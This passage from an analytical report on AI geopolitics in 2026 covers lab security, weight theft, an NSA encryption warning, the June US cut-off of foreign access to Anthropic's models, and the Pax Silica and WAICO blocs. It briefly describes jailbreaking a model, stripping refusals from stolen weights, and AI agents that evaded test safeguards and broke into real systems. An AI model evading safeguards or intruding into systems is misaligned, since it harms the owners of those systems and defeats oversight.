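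Neither company immediately answered Reuters. OpenAI did tighten its security after DeepSeek's success, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a July 2025 Financial Times report. Only employees assigned to a new model could discuss it in shared offices, and some rooms opened only to approved fingerprints. OpenAI kept much of its technology on computers with no internet connection, and its systems blocked any internet connection that had not been specifically approved. These measures resemble some of RAND's recommendations, but seventeen months later the reported rating was still no better than SL3.

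Besides spending more money, a laboratory seeking higher levels of security would have to cut its systems off from outside networks, check its suppliers around the world and keep many of its own researchers away from the weights. In UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese account of the December report, Rosen says this would slow a company's work and make it less competitive. No company wants to accept that disadvantage while its American rivals don't, which is a good argument for requiring all of them to take these measures. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the laboratories to do more. Rosen also wants it to help them by providing classified information about threats and its own specialists. Strategists disagree about whether better security would calm a rival or push it to race harder or attack.

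### Discoveries that nobody has published

As AI models become better at research, a laboratory may have secrets worth stealing besides model weights and training methods. On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of sensitive government networks to speed up their move to stronger encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that it did so because AI companies had privately warned the government of previously unknown weaknesses in encryption now in use. The government did not identify the companies or the weaknesses. Anthropic had published highly theoretical results on encryption two days earlier, but an official said the warning concerned a different discovery.

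It is unclear how serious the discovery is. The NSA called it, together with expected advances in quantum computers, a "significant threat". But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other government offices said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Gupta writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that could break some encryption standards, a stronger claim than the official statements support.

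Even so, a discovery of this kind would be an attractive target. A mathematical method for breaking a code might fit in a few pages, whereas the weights of a very large model can take up a terabyte or more and a thief needs many chips to run them. A country with good mathematicians and no AI industry could use the method, unless it needed enormous computing power itself. The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Stronger encryption would protect new messages but not those already copied, so a stolen method could still be useful years after everybody had upgraded.

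UDN reports the NSA's view that an adversary who stole the findings, or reached them independently, could in theory read a great deal of sensitive Western data. Independent discovery is plausible because Chinese models are only half a year behind. The warning may have made it more likely, because every other government learned from it that there was something to find. The Americans had the same problem in 1945, when Moscow learned from the attack on Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. The NSA presumably decided that defenders needed the information more than attackers did.

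### What a government would do with stolen weights

A government can usually buy access to a model if it only wants good answers. It would steal the weights to use the model in ways that the owner would not allow, or to hide what it does with the model from the owner.

Secrecy is probably the greatest attraction of stolen weights for an intelligence agency. An agency that uses an American company's model to plan an operation against an American target has to send its questions to an American data centre. If it has the weights, it can run the model on its own computers, where nobody else sees the questions. It can also train away the model's refusals.

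Stolen weights are also much better for distillation than purchased answers. Whoever holds them can query the model as often as their chips allow, without paying for answers, and can see the probability of each possible next word, while a customer normally sees only the word selected. They can also look for inputs that make the model behave badly, then try them on the developer's version. If American companies or government offices rely on that version, these inputs may be more valuable to the holder than the work the stolen model can do.

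A laboratory may not yet be selling its newest model, and it may decide never to sell some abilities. If a model were unusually good at finding weaknesses in encryption, for example, its developer would have good reason to keep that ability from ordinary customers. Others could not then get it by buying access or by distilling the public version.

### How long a theft keeps its value

A simple calculation shows why timing matters. Suppose a follower starts 6 months behind and improves its models at half the leader's speed. If the gap is measured in months of the leader's progress, the leader advances by 12 months each year and the follower by 6. Without theft, the gap after *t* months is 6 + *t*/2, or 12 months after a year.

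If the follower steals the leader's best weights on the first day and continues from there at its usual pace, the gap falls to zero and then grows by half a month every month, reaching 6 months after a year. If the follower steals again every 6 months, the gap never exceeds 3 months.

This favors the thief, because it assumes that a laboratory can improve somebody else's model as easily as its own. A less capable laboratory might be able to run the stolen model but not improve it. Its own models would still be 6 months behind the stolen one and would take exactly a year to match it. The leader would then be 12 months ahead of both, and the theft would no longer be of any use.

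| Months behind the leader | Follower can improve the stolen model | Follower can only run it |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, after a year | 12 | 12 |
| One theft at the start, after a year | 6 | 12 |
| A theft every 6 months, at most | 3 | 6 |

A single theft therefore gives a weak follower better AI for a year, while it gives a strong follower a lasting improvement in its position. Either would have to keep stealing to stay close to the leader, and each theft gives the leader another chance to notice and block the next one.

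China's limited compute reduces the value of all these thefts. On Epoch AI's figures, if both countries used the same share of their chips to run the same model, China could run about 14 copies for every 100 in the United States. This gap hardly matters for a task that needs only a few copies, such as looking for a way into one company's network, but it matters far more for automating research.

Chips running a stolen model can't be used to train the next one. If running it slowed a capable follower from half the leader's speed to a quarter, one theft at the start would leave the follower 9 months behind after a year, rather than 6 months. But a stolen model that was good at AI research might make the follower faster.

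The calculation treats quality as a single number and speeds as constant, and it assumes that each theft is instant, complete and successful. It leaves out the work of adapting a model to different chips and any response by the leader. Half speed is only an illustration. The measured gap has stayed near 6 months for some time, which suggests that China is advancing about as fast as the United States, with whatever help it gets from distillation. At equal speed, the gap would stay at 6 months without theft, and a follower that could build on stolen weights would need to steal only once to catch up permanently.

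### Cheaper routes

The value of stolen weights depends on what a government could get without stealing. A state that stole a model already on public sale would be only about four months ahead of where a free download would put it. It would need skilled hackers or a well-placed employee, and it would risk retaliation if caught. The United States imposed sanctions on five companies over one engineer's documents, and would surely respond more strongly to the theft of a leading model.

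A Chinese company that wants to sell a competitive product has little need for an intelligence operation, because distillation and hiring are much safer. It can distil a new American model soon after release, and its engineers can use the model's answers directly. A government that wants good AI for its offices and hospitals has little need for such an operation either, because it can buy access or download a Chinese open-weight model, as a growing number do.

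Theft makes more sense for a government that wants something it can't buy, such as a model its developer has withheld, a private copy for secret work, or a discovery that a laboratory has shared only with the US government. China has the strongest motive, because it has enough chips to run a stolen model on a useful scale and laboratories good enough to improve it. By Anthropic's own account, the best Chinese hackers could probably get past its defences if they tried hard enough.

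If American companies stopped distillation and Washington restricted who could buy access, foreign governments would lose the easier ways of keeping up and would have more reason to try to steal the weights. A laboratory still at SL3 would be poorly prepared to stop them.

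## The cut-off of foreign access to American AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners everywhere from using its two most advanced models. It withdrew the order 18 days later. Allied governments asked for exemptions and talked about depending less on American companies, but they did not break with Washington. The European Union joined an American-led technology pact while its citizens still had no access to the models.

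### Eighteen days

Mythos, the model at the centre of the dispute, is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic considered it too powerful for general release, so from April it gave an early version only to selected companies and agencies, which used it to repair their own systems. The recipients were in more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare providers, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. Australia's security agencies got access about two weeks before the ban, the Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported. The EU negotiated for weeks and was offered access in early June, but lost the offer within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had also just released Fable 5 to the public. It has the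 same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, the newest version of Mythos, but stronger safeguards.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

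On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, as *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported. Those organisations' foreign employees could use it too. The same day, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of vetted partners. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 30 June to say it no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

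The US government aimed the ban at foreigners, but ordinary American customers also lost access to the models for two weeks. American organisations did not have access to a model that foreign ones had lost until 26 June, four days before the government lifted the controls.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

American officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable 5 (get it to ignore its safeguards) and use its hacking abilities. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026). The legal grounds in Lutnick's letter included the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models.

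Anthropic obeyed the directive but disagreed with it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws it found were minor and already known, and other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It said nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness, companies could hardly release any. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

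Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but more than 80 cybersecurity leaders also asked the government to drop the ban. They considered the models only a modest advance on rivals such as China's Kimi 2.7, which anyone can download. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported abilities support the government's concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

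The legal theory behind the ban matters to other governments because Washington could use it again. American export law traditionally covers goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country or reach a foreigner. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that a foreigner who only uses software on an American computer, over the internet, does not receive an export. In his letter, Lutnick treated such use as an export. If that is lawful, the government can cut off foreign users of almost any American model by writing to the company that runs it. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

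Foreign officials could also have read the ban as part of a feud between the US government and Anthropic. Bove (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the ban "baffling" because the same administration was relaxing controls on selling advanced chips to China. But the limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the government's concern went beyond one company.

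American officials understood the danger of depending on AI that someone else controls. On 5 June, a week before the ban, the administration instructed its agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system that American forces relied on. Hendrix points out that the administration then compelled Anthropic to disable AI systems that allied governments relied on.

### Exemptions and "trusted partners"

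The British government spent the weekend after the order lobbying to restore British users' access. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption. An unnamed official told the New York Post that exempting even a G7 ally would be "completely illogical", in a report reposted as Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). If the danger was a Chinese or Russian agent with a jailbreak, restoring millions of British accounts would have given that agent more ways in. Officials expected to lift the ban for everyone or for no one, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and they later lifted it for everyone.

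Leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, on 15 June. At the opening dinner, Lutnick and representatives of several countries discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies, and that G7 members wanted the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China.

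Two days later the leaders had lunch with 11 technology executives. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, said that nobody had addressed the ban "head-on", according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). The conversation kept returning to China. President Macron of France afterwards promised a forum in which democracies would set common standards for the most advanced models, with a ministerial meeting in September. Mensch was wary of this because he thought American companies might offer to write the standards and then export them, which would entrench their position abroad.

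The partners that Washington approved on 26 June were all American. After Washington lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend Mythos to international partners. Anthropic also agreed to let federal officials test new models before release, so American officials may examine a model before foreign users can buy it.

Allied access to Mythos was still patchy in September. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it did not have the newer Mythos 5.1 (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving the institute early access. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology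 companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It is unclear whether Washington had any part in Anthropic's decision.

A trusted-partner scheme could help a leading country keep other governments from uniting against it, because each would avoid any coalition that might jeopardize its place in the scheme. In June 2026 the Trump administration instead refused access to its closest ally and left all the excluded governments in the same position. That gave them a common grievance, but the ban ended before they could do much about it.

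### What governments said, spent and signed

British ministers spoke strongly about the ban, but the funding they could cite predated it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, called AI capability "the central question" for national security and defence. The government had already set up a £500 million fund for British AI developers, and private investors were planning another £1 billion of AI infrastructure. By the autumn Narayan was promising stronger cyber defences and considering a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). These measures might reduce the damage from AI, but they would not give Britain a substitute if Washington withdrew an American model.

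In Australia, the most prominent calls for sovereign AI came from outside government. The head of the Australian Computer Society wanted the country to build more skill and capability at home, while expecting it to keep benefiting from global platforms. A university's chief AI officer warned that any process relying on the American models could break without notice. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later signed the September statement on controlling advanced AI, described below, which does not address replacing American models.

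Canada's response was more ambitious. Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, because so many organisations depended on one supplier. In June his government released a national strategy, AI for All, whose aims include Canadian-controlled infrastructure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* quotes David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, as saying that his country did not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers", the giant American cloud companies. But the article also compares the C$2 billion that the government committed to computing in 2024 with the C$13 billion that Meta plans to invest in a single data centre in Alberta.

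Japan and India reacted less visibly. Both already belonged to Pax Silica, the American-led pact that the EU was about to join, and neither was among the first signatories of the September statement. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain signed it through their foreign ministers. The Emirates and Norway, which was one of the statement's two organisers, host data centres built under a partnership between the American government and OpenAI. They were therefore hedging by calling for international control of AI while tying part of their infrastructure to the United States.

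As a group, the excluded governments complained, consulted one another and continued with existing plans. They had little time to do more, because a national budget takes months to prepare and access was restored before most parliaments could have debated a response.

### Why the EU signed Pax Silica anyway

The EU's public response was restrained. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said after the G7 lunch that Europe and the United States should work together on AI. Politicians outside the Commission were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation could be "unplugged overnight" if it depended on others for technology.

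A week later the Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on the EU's behalf. The United States had launched the initiative in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI chips and the minerals needed to make them. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), published on 25 June, presented the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Anthropic still could not offer its best models to any European customer, which made the claim awkward. France had called the pact a form of colonisation, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*.

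The EU had decided to join Pax Silica, the US-led chip alliance, before the cut-off, so the cut-off cannot have driven that decision. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU was about to join, and Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) reports that the member states' ambassadors authorised the Commission to do so early that month. The cut-off does not seem to have changed the decision either, since the Commission could have postponed the signing in protest, with little to lose, and chose not to.

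The Commission may have gone ahead with signing because it saw China as the larger danger, as Walt's balance-of-threat theory would predict. It may have wanted a share in whatever the American side had to offer, as Schweller would expect, or assumed that the ban would not last. Signing also committed it to little, because Pax Silica is a declaration of intent and not a binding treaty, as Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* explains. The signature fits badly with the idea that states resist the leader simply because it leads, but it doesn't show which of the other motives mattered most.

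### The September statement

On 21 September the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, together with von der Leyen, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched it. The leaders and ministers asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asked governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious accidents. They also wanted members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and call states together when AI reached certain levels of capability.

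The appeal commits its signatories to very little. It creates no agency, defines no capability thresholds and requires no tests, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. The EU's AI law does impose obligations on developers, but it predates the appeal. The United States and China, which have authority over nearly all the leading developers, did not sign. Britain, France, Japan and India were also missing from the first list of signatories, though other countries could still join.

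Twelve of the twenty countries are treaty allies of the United States, mostly members of NATO, so this is not a coalition against it either. The rest include Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the two Gulf states, which have little in common except that none of them builds the most advanced models. The signatories did not demand guaranteed access to American AI. Their closest request was that stronger oversight not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits.

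The organisers also gave a different reason for acting. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he was responding to concerns raised by people at AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The signatories' text refers to AI systems that had evaded test safeguards and broken into real computer systems, as OpenAI's agents did at the software company Hugging Face in July. It doesn't mention the June ban. The signatories were worried about what advanced models might do, while the ban had raised a separate worry about who could switch the models off. A government could hold both worries, but they call for different remedies, and stricter control of AI could even mean more restrictions on foreign users.

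### Canada and the European Union

The agreement that looks most like a new bloc is the "Alliance for the Future", which Canada and the EU announced at a summit in Montreal on 30 October. They promised to cooperate on AI models, computing capacity and "trusted and sovereign" cloud services, according to Anews' *EU, Canada launch new alliance for future with deals on defense* (2026). AI was one of many subjects, alongside defence, minerals, energy, student exchanges and aid to Ukraine.

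The parts closest to taking effect are fairly modest. Canada and the EU finished the main negotiations on a digital trade agreement, which will set rules for data crossing borders. Canada is joining EuroHPC, the body that coordinates Europe's shared supercomputers, so its researchers will be able to use them. Canada and the European Investment Bank finished negotiating an agreement to bring European money into Canadian minerals. The Brussels Times' *Canada–EU pact targets resilience in supply chains, digital trade and LNG* lists these alongside plans that still need negotiation or study. Shared supercomputers help researchers who have too few chips, but the two sides did not promise to train a model together or to supply each other if Washington cut off access again.

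The leaders did not agree on what to call the relationship. Von der Leyen had proposed making Canada an "associate member" of the EU, and Carney took up the phrase. Some member states, led by Germany, resisted the term, and the joint statement left it out. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, described the association in a post as "everything short of a full EU membership". Carney posted the same day, in French, that it would be far from full membership but would still make Canada the first associate member. Enikos' *ΕΕ και Καναδάς αλλάζουν τον γεωπολιτικό χάρτη* (2026) reproduces both posts. Canada and the EU hope to define the association by their 2027 summit.

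Germany's resistance to the wording is a small example of why coalitions form slowly. The German chancellor had signed the September appeal with Carney, and Germany had launched a technology alliance with Canada in February. Germany was willing to cooperate with Canada but not yet to change what EU membership means.

### How much the ban caused

The order of events makes it much less likely that the ban caused this whole burst of activity, although anyone who looked only at the months after June could easily think it did.

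| Step | Date | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Canada-EU Digital Partnership Council | First meeting December 2025 | Regular talks |
| Canada-Germany Sovereign Technology Alliance | February 2026 | Declaration of intent |
| Canada's AI statements with Norway and Finland | March and April 2026 | Joint statements |
| EU technological sovereignty package | 3 June 2026 | Proposals, including a new chips law |
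| **American ban on foreign access** | **12 to 30 June 2026** | **Licence requirement, then withdrawn** |
| EU joins Pax Silica | Late June 2026, approved before the ban | Non-binding declaration |
| Statement by 20 countries and the Commission | 21 September 2026 | Non-binding appeal |
| Canada-EU Alliance for the Future | 30 October 2026 | Some agreements near completion, many plans |

Canada, Germany, Norway and Finland were building ties before the ban. Four months before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) described an effort to bring trusted partners together on advanced technology. Ministers from Canada and Norway met in February, and the Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) followed in April. All four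 governments signed the September appeal, but they would probably have worked together in some form even without the ban.

The Council on Foreign Relations cites both the Mythos shutdown and the continuing trade war as reasons for Canada to manage its dependence on the United States. At Davos in January, Carney had urged countries to avoid having to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". Hendrix wrote the day after the ban that tensions over technological sovereignty were already "at a boiling point".

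The exclusion was also mild. Foreign customers lost access to two models for less than three weeks, and kept Anthropic's older models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and every open-weight model they could download. The British government had reason to expect a general reversal, unlike after the McMahon Act of 1946. The June ban is therefore weak evidence of how states would respond to a long exclusion from all leading models.

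The cut-off probably mattered most by making people take more seriously a danger they had already described. Before June, a minister who wanted money for domestic AI had to argue that Washington might one day cut off an ally, whereas afterwards the minister could point to a time it had happened. That could help to win a budget fight a year later, so the effect would not yet show in spending. The first changes may well come from hospitals and banks that arrange a second supplier or keep a downloadable model ready, because this costs far less than building a national model.

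The less dramatic dispute over Mythos 5.1 could matter more in the long run. When the US government banned two models outright, every foreign customer lost them on the same day and had the same complaint. If companies instead release each new model to Americans first and to selected foreigners some months later, each ally will have a reason to negotiate separately for earlier access. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called the report about Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come".

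## The two AI blocs and the states between them

The United States and China both spent 2026 recruiting other governments to their AI groups. The American-led group, Pax Silica, deals mainly with the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. China's World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) offers training, a say in technical standards and help for poorer countries. Many governments would like their companies to run Chinese models on American chips, and some companies already do.

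### What members sign and what they get

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica declaration on 12 December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Members agree to cooperate on critical minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and data centres, so that they depend less on suppliers that might cut them off, mainly China. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories to the declaration by August 2026, and 35 to a separate American statement on wider access to AI.

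In return, members can hope for American technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes the initiative's aim "to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, and describes this as a reversal of the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier American plan to ration chips by country, which Washington dropped in May 2025. But the declaration is not binding, and the June 2026 cut-off applied to Britain, Japan and Australia even though they were members.

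Joining can also bring unwelcome requests. The Philippines signed on to Pax Silica in April 2026 and plans a 4,000-acre industrial zone under the initiative. In May, the head of the Philippine agency responsible said that the United States had asked for the zone to operate under American law and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, denied seeking immunity.

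China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025 but could not get formal approval for it that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation. It is meant to coordinate AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to help developing countries build their own skills.

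The specific promises are modest. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training and seminar places over five years. That is 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. He also promised centres for applying AI, to be set up with groups such as the African Union and BRICS, a club of large emerging economies.

Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 30 and 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement at home (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). WAICO therefore has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica, but it has hardly begun work.

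The table shows where countries stood in September 2026.

| Position, September 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica only | United States, Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel, Germany, India, United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Philippines and others, plus the EU |
| WAICO only | China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Iran and others |
| Both | Kazakhstan |
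| In Pax Silica, considering WAICO | Singapore |

### A demand for exclusivity

The American government now wants members to choose between the two blocs. Business Standard quotes the State Department as saying that no country can be a trusted partner "while substantively engaging in initiatives that advance a competing vision for super intelligence". The word "substantively" leaves Washington room to tolerate a partner that signs the Chinese agreement but does little to implement it.

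In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed the American statement on access. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the draft rules out "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" without naming China. Under that wording, Washington could also object to a European or Japanese project with no connection to China. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine whether officials would send it.

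China says it is not asking other states to choose between the blocs. Xi told the Shanghai conference that AI should be a "symphony of global collaboration" instead of one country's "solo performance", and the Chinese embassy in Washington said that AI "should not be owned by major countries". China accepted Kazakhstan as a founding member three weeks after that country joined Pax Silica. But Chinese officials lobbied Southeast Asian governments hard before the launch and offered "exclusive privileges" to those that backed the plan, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*.

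Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says the two countries differ in tone because the United States already has a network of allies, while China has to win over countries that are free to refuse. If he is right, China may become less open once it no longer needs to attract members.

### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, went to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica, then to Shanghai in July to sign the WAICO agreement. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev attended the Shanghai conference and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. In September Kazakhstan also signed the 20-country appeal for control of the most advanced models.

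Kazakhstan has 21 million people and lies between Russia and China. It wants investment, skilled jobs and some influence over standards, and it can offer critical minerals and cheap electricity for data centres. Early in 2026 the government signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, to build a "data centre valley". Kazakh officials report a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025. The two figures are hard to compare, because the first is the most a project might cost over several years and the second is a single year's investment.

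Washington could force Kazakhstan to choose a side by holding up the Nvidia chips, because no Chinese supplier could replace them in large numbers. Beijing could respond by slowing trade and investment, and China will still be Kazakhstan's neighbour if American interest fades. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told Business Standard that the country was in a "very precarious spot", but also said that "everyone is hedging".

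Kazakhstan had joined both groups before the draft American letter became public, and was still a member of both in the autumn. Other governments can learn more from how Washington treats Kazakhstan than from the wording of the letter's warning. Singapore's government told parliament on 9 September, weeks after the letter was reported, that it was still considering China's invitation.

### The United Arab Emirates

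The Emirates have already given up one Chinese supplier. Under American pressure, G42, Abu Dhabi's leading AI company, agreed in 2023 to phase out its Huawei equipment, and it then sold its shares in Chinese technology firms. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. A year later the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026.

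They want advanced chips and an economy that depends less on oil. In return they can offer cheap energy and a lot of money to invest. They have also been useful in the Iran conflict. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) quotes Helberg praising the courage they had shown "throughout this incredibly trying time", and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East carried a headline about relaxed chip curbs for the Emirates after their support in the conflict. Their military help may therefore have won them better terms on chips.

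The bargain covered hardware much more than software. In 2025 G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The Carnegie Endowment also reports American worries that the Emirates are working more with China on AI.

Washington could demand that the Emirates stop using Chinese models, or restrict chip supplies if it found Chinese companies training models in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates would find it hard to refuse, because their half-built campus is little use without American processors. Their investment has made them more dependent on Washington than they were in 2023, although American companies that rely on the campus would also suffer if Washington cut it off.

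### India

The United States left India out of the founding group of Pax Silica, and some opposition politicians in Delhi complained. India signed in February 2026. At the signing, Helberg said the signatories say "no to weaponised dependency", according to The Tribune's *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. Four months later, the US government cut off Indian users of Anthropic's two newest models.

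India has not balanced this by joining the Chinese organisation. It is not among the 29 founders listed in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, or the eight countries that signed at the end of July. But Financial Express lists India among the countries where China plans AI application centres, so Beijing still hopes to work with India.

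India needs chips, capital and access to the best models. It can offer one of the world's largest markets, a large supply of software engineers and its standing among developing countries. Joining WAICO would help China to lead those same countries, which gives India a reason to stay out. Security gives it another reason. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020, and Pakistan, which China helped to acquire nuclear weapons, is a founding member of WAICO.

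India therefore leans more towards the United States than its tradition of non-alignment suggests. But it has no defence alliance with the United States, and American officials worry about what the Carnegie Endowment calls its "deepening technology dependencies" on China. If Washington made chips conditional on removing Chinese technology from Indian industry, India would have to choose between the two. Another American cut-off would push India away from the United States and towards its own models and open-weight ones.

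### Why Chinese companies give their models away

A government that wants to stay out of both blocs can still download a Chinese model, because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. They also charge much less for online access than American companies do.

The strategic explanation for China's cheap and open-weight models is that they weaken American leverage. Analysts interviewed by Reuters, as summarised by Financial Express, think China is using the models to gain influence while WAICO builds a coalition around access. Kroenig's reasoning about nuclear suppliers implies that a runner-up would do this. Brookings notes that nearly free Chinese models close to the frontier also weaken the case for anyone else to spend heavily on a general-purpose model.

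One explanation for why Chinese companies release their models' weights is commercial. The companies are short of chips and cannot serve the whole world from their data centres, but customers who download the weights run the models on their own chips. Many foreign customers don't want to send data to China, and with a downloaded model they don't have to. Outside developers also find faults and build products that make the model more popular, and its maker can then sell cloud services or a stronger version.

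Commercial motives seem enough to explain most releases. Meta, an American company, published its Llama models while it was trailing OpenAI, and nobody attributes that to a plan to weaken the United States. Alibaba published many Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max, its largest of 2025, to itself, which also fits a commercial motive. But the commercial and strategic explanations both predict that companies that are behind will publish their models, so what Chinese companies do while they are behind can't show which explanation is right. The strategic explanation would look much stronger if a Chinese company took the lead and still gave away its best model.

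The Chinese state is more directly involved in financing AI abroad. AidData, a research group at the College of William & Mary, found official Chinese grants and loans for projects that use or support AI in at least 77 low- and middle-income countries. Nigeria, Zambia and Ghana are among the largest recipients.

Users of open-weight models are still partly dependent on their suppliers. Nobody can switch off a model that users have already downloaded, but they will get the next one only if a Chinese company publishes it and Beijing allows it. At the current pace of progress, a country that stopped receiving new releases would be badly out of date within a year or two.

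### What Russia has received

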